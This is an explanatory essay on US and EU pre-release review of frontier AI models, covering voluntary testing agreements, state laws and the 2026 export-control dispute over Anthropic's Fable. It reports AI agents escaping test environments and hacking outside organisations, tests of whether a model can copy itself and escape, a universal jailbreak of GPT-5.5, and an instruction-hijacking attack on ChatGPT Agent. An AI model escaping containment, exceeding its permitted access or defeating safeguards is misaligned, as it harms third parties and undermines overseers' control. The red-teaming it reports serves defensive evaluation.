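# Should a government board review AI models before release, or should review stay voluntary?

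## What pre-release review is, and what "licensing" can mean

In pre-release review, someone other than the team that built an artificial intelligence model examines it before the developer makes it available to others. The reviewer may be a separate group inside the same company, an outside firm or a government office. In the United States in 2026, developers of the most capable models let the government test those models by agreement. An executive order of June 2026 kept that arrangement voluntary, and bills now before Congress would add legal powers to it. The dispute is over whether a public body should be able to refuse a release. People on both sides use "licensing" to mean quite different systems, which makes the dispute harder to follow.

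The models at issue are frontier models, general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Lawmakers want a threshold that a company can check in advance, so most of them base it on the amount of computation used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and industry commitments by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual American threshold as 10^26 arithmetic operations and the European Union's as 10^25. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two.

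Computing power is only a stand-in for a model's ability. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators that a compute threshold would be the easiest to write but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). To address this, the EU lets its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, add smaller ones to the list.

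### From the end of training to release

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer then adjusts the weights with further data (fine-tuning), trains the model to refuse certain requests, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and tests it. Altman told the senators that this work took OpenAI well over six months for GPT-4. It included "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke the behaviour the developer hopes to prevent, and deciding what the standard for release should be.

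A test result therefore applies to the model as it was tested. It may no longer hold if someone gives the same weights a new tool or removes the model's refusals. The developer may also use the model for its own work long before customers can, which is called internal deployment. A review at release comes too late to cover that use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, addressed this by applying its main prohibition to any use beyond training and evaluation, as well as to release.

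An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. All the American bills that CSIS tracked cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model itself.

For cyberattacks, testers can give the model software to attack and see what it finds. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released only to a restricted group in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. For biological weapons, the useful measure is how much the model adds to what a person could already learn. SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" included that comparison, leaving out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. For loss of control, Altman gave the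 example in 2023 of testing whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. The EU's code of practice for these models also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

### Five arrangements

In order of increasing public power, the possible arrangements are these.

1. The developer reviews itself. OpenAI did this with GPT-4: it chose the tests, brought in the outside experts and decided when the result was good enough. Large developers now mostly work from a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

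2. The government tests by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A developer may decline without legal penalty. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described a federal review of this voluntary kind for OpenAI's Astra model, under a framework that can give officials access for up to 30 days.

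3. Testing or disclosure is compulsory, but nobody can refuse release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must disclose whether they used an outside evaluator but need not use one. Illinois has since approved a bill, SB 315, that makes outside evaluation an obligation.

4. The developer may release unless an authority issues a stop order, which blocks or withdraws a particular model. The EU has had a power of this kind since August 2026, on top of duties that would otherwise belong under the previous heading.

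5. The developer may not release until an authority approves. The familiar examples come from other industries. At the 2023 hearing Senator Lindsey Graham pointed to nuclear power plants, which nobody in the United States may simply decide to build, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

Companies can release a model in the European Union without the AI Office's approval. A company must still notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and it must assess and reduce the model's risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Companies that signed the code of practice also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of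 Practice*, a law firm's summary.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out, article by article, the Office's powers to intervene. The Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model directly, with access to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

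The Commission describes technical talks with the companies as its first tool and its formal powers as a fallback, but it has begun to use the formal powers too. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this the first such remark made in connection with specific incidents. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers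 a model that escapes from its testing environment. If it doesn't, the strongest power now in force over frontier models has a gap at the stage that pre-release review is meant to address.

The practical difference between a stop order and an approval regime is that if the authority does nothing, the model can be released under the first but not the second. An approval regime also tends to move the burden of proof to the developer, who has to make the case that the model is safe enough, whereas an authority that wants to stop a model has to find something wrong with it.

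A review clock sets a time limit and a rule for what happens when it runs out. It can blur the line between the power to approve a release and the power to stop one. If an approval authority has 30 days to act and its silence counts as consent, its power is close to that of issuing a stop order, except that the developer has to wait before release. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed office can hold a model back without making a decision.

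Timing matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A withdrawal order can remove such a model from the developer's website, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

### Three things called a licence

A government can license the company that builds models, each model, or the people who test them. Suppose a developer, Alder, has just finished training a model called Alder-3. Alder's tests show that the model is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software, and that its safeguards block most, but not all, requests to attack real systems.

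Suppose first that the law licenses developers. Alder holds a licence on condition that it tests each model before release, manages risks and reports incidents. It runs the tests, writes up the weakness in the safeguards, and decides for itself whether to release the model. The authority may audit Alder afterwards and, as a last resort, revoke its licence. Revocation would shut down all of Alder's licensed business over one model, so there is reason to doubt that an authority would do it often. A newcomer without a licence could not lawfully release even a harmless model above the threshold.

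If the law licenses models, Alder needs approval for Alder-3 itself, whatever its standing as a company. Alder submits the model and the test results, and officials decide whether the remaining weakness is acceptable. They might approve the model only for a few vetted customers. Alder then has to apply again for Alder-4. The law also needs some rule for the updates in between, since a new tool or more fine-tuning can change what the model can do.

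"Licensing" can also mean licensing the evaluators, though this is further from what most people mean by the word. The government checks that certain private bodies, called independent verification organizations, are competent and independent, and Alder has one of them examine Alder-3 against a set standard. Government officials may never look at the model themselves. The licence determines who examines the model, but the consequences of a bad report depend on the rest of the law, which might require only that the report be published or might ban the release.

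A single law could use all three, so someone who says they are for or against "licensing AI" has not said whether any official could refuse a model. The early American proposals show how easy it is to confuse these meanings.

### History: 2023 to 2025

These proposals are history, and none of those for licensing became law.

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms. Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, and required audits by independent experts. The licence seems to be for developers. Each model would have to pass the tests, but Altman did not say who would administer them. He later said that he meant the scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence,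 not for the models of the day. Marcus wanted a safety review before any wide deployment, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both, arguing for rules on particular uses of AI and seeing no need for a new agency.

In September 2023 two members of the subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for a law. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework would mainly license developers. It required information about each model and gave the body power to audit, but did not describe a decision on each release.

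The name "Board of Frontier Models" comes from California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Early versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers. An analysis for a State Assembly committee proposed placing this division under a board. Wiener dropped the division in August, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but the board stayed in the bill. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

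The board would have been much weaker than its name suggests. It would have approved regulations and guidance before they took effect, but it would not have reviewed individual models. The regulations and guidance would have set out what counted as a covered model, how auditors should work and how developers might prevent unreasonable risks. The board's nine members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one person from the AI industry and one from the open-source community.

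Under SB 1047, developers would have tested their own models. The bill forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, but each developer would have judged that risk itself. A developer's first statement of compliance was due within 30 days after release. The state's Attorney General could then sue, and a court could issue an injunction. Of the five arrangements, SB 1047 is closest to the stop order, with a court holding the power to issue it.

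Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention prior approval of models, which the bill had not proposed.

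By the following spring, President Donald Trump had returned to office and made it a priority to remove what he saw as barriers to AI innovation. On 8 May 2025 Altman appeared before the Senate again, at the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, attacked European-style rules in his opening statement. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported Altman as saying that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that he used the word for something much milder, proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. Rejecting either would be a large change from Altman's position two years earlier.

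Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. States kept legislating, with lighter bills than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the similar RAISE Act in December. Both bills had at some point required outside evaluation or audit, but legislators removed the requirement, according to CSIS.

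## Voluntary review: what developers have agreed to and what they have done

No federal law requires an American developer to show a new model to the government, but developers have agreed to do so, first in agreements with CAISI and then under a framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. In September, six companies added promises about their internal checks. Some states have turned older promises into legal requirements.

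### Testing by CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the office that has since become CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

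A test begins when the developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, and CAISI may continue testing after release. Developers frequently supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test even if it knows the answers, so evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse to measure its underlying ability. To test the safeguards, they need the version customers will get.

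Evaluators from other parts of government may join CAISI's staff. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, which presumably lets the testers use secret information about weapons or foreign hacking.

Developers can use the findings to improve their products, and officials learn what the models can do and how American ones compare with foreign ones. NIST did not mention any duty to publish anything. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. CAISI has no power to block a model, so it had not stopped the release of these. A developer may hold a model back because it is unfinished or too expensive to run.

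NIST also did not specify a minimum length for a test or a consequence for a bad result. The announcement refers only to "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds that a model can help someone attack a power grid, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do about it.

### The order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign a more ambitious order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, describes the version he signed on 2 June as scaled back, with a voluntary review window of 30 days. The figure is correct, but the order counts the 30 days from an event most readers would not expect.

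Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide, after consulting other officials, which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if so, can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

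So the 30 days end when selected outsiders get the model, which may be long before the public does. Suppose a developer, Alder, plans to give Alder-3 to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. The government could have the model from 1 September, three months before its public release. Alder could also wait until 24 September to give the government access and stay within the framework, because the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. If Alder had no plans for trusted partners, it would be unclear from the order when the government's access should begin.

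The government also helps the developer choose the trusted partners. Under the order, early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and another section sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches. A model that is very good at finding flaws is useful to defenders if they get it first. The framework therefore works more as a head start for defenders than as a judgement on whether the model should be released. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it specifies that Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

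The order's framework is narrower than CAISI's agreements. It covers models only on the basis of their hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology. The order also shifts the lead from CAISI to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which design the framework. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted.

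### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document of fewer than 400 words. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

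The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after deployment, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

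The promise about break-ins followed several disclosures by developers. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The Joint Commitment is mostly about companies and much less about particular models. An auditor could find that Alder's monitoring works well without deciding whether Alder-3 is safe to release, and the reported terms do not require a company to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) also noted, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

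It has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to put the steps into law. In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke its word, but added that nobody could simply dismiss such codes while calls for regulation were growing. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework". Londono (2026) was more positive in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, and saw it as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a step forward.

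Which companies take part depends on the arrangement. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Joint Commitment. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but neither was among the companies CAISI named in May.

Trump first spoke of a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early October he instead assigned the issue to a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

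The original document had no dates. The force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed some with them, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has agreed to | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety monitoring team of its own staff | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
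| Publish a dated plan for building technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal rules that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| Try to hold a board committee meeting on whether it has kept its promises | End of January 2027 |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called these deadlines speedy, and four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline to finish, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before an outsider had examined anything. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

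### How companies kept earlier promises

The first of these deadlines is still weeks away, so the best evidence comes from an older set of pledges. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what each significant new model could do.

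*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

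The study gave credit only for what companies had disclosed publicly. A company that scored zero for security might protect its weights badly, or protect them well without disclosing it. The sixteen signatories also included firms whose main business is not training frontier models, which probably lowered the average. The scores do show that, two years on, an outsider could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. The study had no comparison group, so it can't be used to measure how much of the good behaviour came from the pledges, and OpenAI, for example, might have done most of the same things without them.

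Later grades are no better, though they measure something broader. In the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers on their safety practices. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute campaigns for binding rules on AI, and a different panel might have graded more generously. It is harder to explain the gap between the leaders and the rest, most of whom got a D, by strict grading.

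Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish any safety documentation for it until about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and took that to mean a report could wait. But people outside Google could already use the model, and the report was meant to tell them about its risks. The 2023 commitments contained no rule on whether they covered experimental releases, and no one was responsible for deciding.

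### What testers found

Government tests have a better record than promises to publish. Some of the clearest examples involve the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with developers' agreement and, like CAISI, cannot block a release.

In December 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on tests they had run before OpenAI released o1. The American team gave the model 40 public hacking exercises. It solved 45 percent of them, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. Officials can use results like these to see how fast a dangerous ability is growing, but developers can't learn from them what to fix. The testers made no recommendation about release.

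Tests of safeguards help the developer more directly. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other tools for its user. CAISI got early access, which helped its staff learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws. The flaws looked useless at first because other defences blocked them, but the testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

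Both sides did impressive work. The discovery came after release, so a review that ended on release day would have missed it.

The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse at about the same time. OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections switched off, and let them see the internal reasoning of the monitor that screens conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its software in response to some and retrained its filters in response to others.

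In April 2026, the institute's experts tried to get GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks and found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had given them to try. The method took six hours to develop and also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). But the version it sent back for checking had a configuration error, so the institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

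Six hours of expert time is not much for an attacker with money, so the finding was serious, and OpenAI responded to it. Its changes may well have been enough, but only OpenAI could judge that, and it also decided not to wait for a second check. If a rule had required the tester's confirmation, a configuration error would have delayed the release until someone corrected it, possibly by only a few days.

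### What state laws now require

California law now requires some of what companies used to promise. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers that pass the computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish an assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. A delay like Google's in 2025 could now bring a fine of up to $1 million.

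Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also summarize the risks from their internal use of models and send these summaries to the state.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. Its requirements begin in January 2027. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring outside evaluations under SB 315.

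These laws leave the central parts of pre-release review voluntary. None of the three states requires a developer to give government testers access to an unreleased model, and none lets officials block its release because of test results. In California, developers also write their own frameworks. The law can punish a company for ignoring the limits it sets in its framework, which gives the company a reason to state them loosely.

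### The case for keeping review voluntary

Supporters of voluntary review argue that officials can start at once, without waiting for Congress. They say developers will show more to a partner than to an authority that can punish them, and that their engineers will work with the testers to fix the problems they find. They add that the parties can quickly change a procedure that works badly, whereas a statute may remain in force for decades.

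The record mostly supports them on speed. CAISI and its predecessor began testing without a statute and finished more than 40 evaluations less than two years after the first agreements. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills now proposed, would take effect only after 18 months, and many models will be released in that time.

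The Joint Commitment is a weaker example. The companies signed it quickly because it contained so little. Adding dates took nine weeks, and those dates are for hiring people and writing plans. Voluntary arrangements can start quickly when a capable tester already exists, as CAISI did by 2026, but they don't create auditors who know how to examine a frontier model any faster than a law does.

There is also real support for the argument that companies are more candid when review is voluntary. OpenAI let British officials see unreleased safeguards and a monitor's internal reasoning, and developers routinely give CAISI models without their protections. A company that expected a fine for each weakness might well share less and involve its lawyers. But under voluntary review, companies choose what to show. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised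 concerns about the cybersecurity of its models and that the company ignored them. This was months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A tester invited to examine a finished model has no particular reason to come across those emails, but an authority with the power to demand documents might.

The one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent is probably the best single piece of evidence for voluntary review, but it is less clear that the repair depended on OpenAI's freedom to refuse the test. OpenAI had a strong reason to fix a flaw that let attackers impersonate its customers, and it would have had the same reason if the law had required the test. Developers and testers both want to fix problems that harm the developer's own users. But a model that helps someone build a weapon harms people who may never have been customers, and commercial interest is a less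 reliable incentive for the developer to fix that.

Voluntary review is easy to change, whether to strengthen or weaken it. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI without going to Congress, and testers can add a new kind of test when a new danger appears. An administration can drop a test just as easily. The June order shrank in the twelve days between the draft and the signing, reportedly because one former adviser had concerns, and under the version Trump signed, hacking ability is the only criterion for selecting models for early access. A company can also change its mind. NIST announced no penalty for refusing a test, so the main restraint is how customers, staff and officials would react. Government pressure can make refusal harder, but then the arrangement is less voluntary than its defenders describe.

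The record has the least evidence on what developers do when a test result is bad and acting on it would be expensive. One encouraging sign is that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. So a developer will sometimes stop without an order. But OpenAI did so during a public outcry over its agents' hacking and just before a meeting at the White House, when going ahead would also have harmed the company. Waiting is harder when the public is paying less attention and a competitor is about to release, and no published test shows what a developer does then.

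## When voluntary review is compulsory in effect

In law, a review is voluntary if a developer can refuse it without a penalty. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic refused the Trump administration's request to withdraw a new model, and within hours the Commerce Department used export law to restrict the model. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a White House request to limit the release of its next model. Officials still describe federal review as voluntary, but Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that it had already become compulsory. Ball and the officials disagree about some of the facts and about what "voluntary" means.

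### Three tests

One way to judge whether review is voluntary is to look at what a company loses by refusing. Review is voluntary if Alder can turn down a government test and lose only what its engineers might have learned from it, but not if officials respond by taking away something Alder already had, such as the freedom to sell its model abroad. Government contracts are an intermediate case. The government may choose its suppliers, but a contract can be worth so much that no company would give it up to avoid a test.

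Another test is whether the company knows the criteria beforehand. Suppose officials have announced that they will ask for a delay only if a model can break into a well-defended network without help. Alder can then check whether its model can do that. If it doesn't know what officials are looking for, the safest course is to agree to whatever they ask.

It also matters whether the company can challenge a decision, in court or at least before a more senior official who has to give reasons.

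Whether a review is voluntary depends largely on what a company would lose by refusing it. A compulsory review can still meet the other two tests, published criteria and a right of appeal. But when a company would lose a lot by refusing, those tests show whether rules limit the officials' power or the company depends on their goodwill.

### The White House debate of May 2026

In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the options included a formal government review before a model reached the market, though some officials wanted only early access, with no power to block a release.

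Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further on 6 May, when he told Fox News that models that might create vulnerabilities should be "released to the wild after they have been proven safe", and added, "Just like an FDA drug." This would require developers to prove their models safe and get approval before release. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and would rely on innovators, "not bureaucracy". She did not mention drug approval, but Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, took her post as a sign that such a regime was unlikely. Mitchell also reported that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Developers could still have refused review, but they would have lost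 a very large customer.

David Sacks's concerns reportedly helped to sink the draft of 21 May. Officials had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, but he still feared that voluntary review might one day become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. When Trump signed the final version on 2 June, Sacks defended it by saying that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported.

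Executive Order 14409 doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, but it doesn't prohibit licensing under another law either, and a later section leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought officials were treating voluntary review as compulsory could not sue them for breaking the order.

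### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards, to the public. The same day, it gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had worked with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had also told officials about the planned release several times and that they had not objected.

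On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

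Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why this was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. American users could lawfully have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

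Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has done so fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities Lutnick cited. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

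Neither is likely to cover the case. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or source code, so treating this access as a release of the technology is a stretch. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible but called the letter "standardless".

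The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks compared what the bypass made possible to an operable cyberweapon. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to cooperate, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that describes CAISI's view fairly, the government's own testers had less reason for alarm than the officials who issued the order.

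However serious the danger was, Anthropic had refused a request and lost its best product within hours. It also had no criteria to follow, because industry and government had not agreed how serious a bypass must be before anyone has to act. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. These included what would persuade him to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether the department had evaluated other models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

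Those affected by a formal order can at least challenge it in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown still described the suit as pending on 30 June, the day the department lifted the controls. Even a successful lawsuit may be decided only after the weeks that matter most to a developer.

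The department had begun to relax the controls on 26 June, when it allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. In his letter that day, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to important models, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research.

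These promises are weak evidence of what a developer would agree to freely, because Anthropic was negotiating while the government kept the company's best models off the market. Anthropic may have wanted to make them anyway, and it described them as partly a continuation of its earlier work with the government.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to limit the rollout while the administration built its framework for testing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. In practice, OpenAI sent officials names and got feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees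 to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

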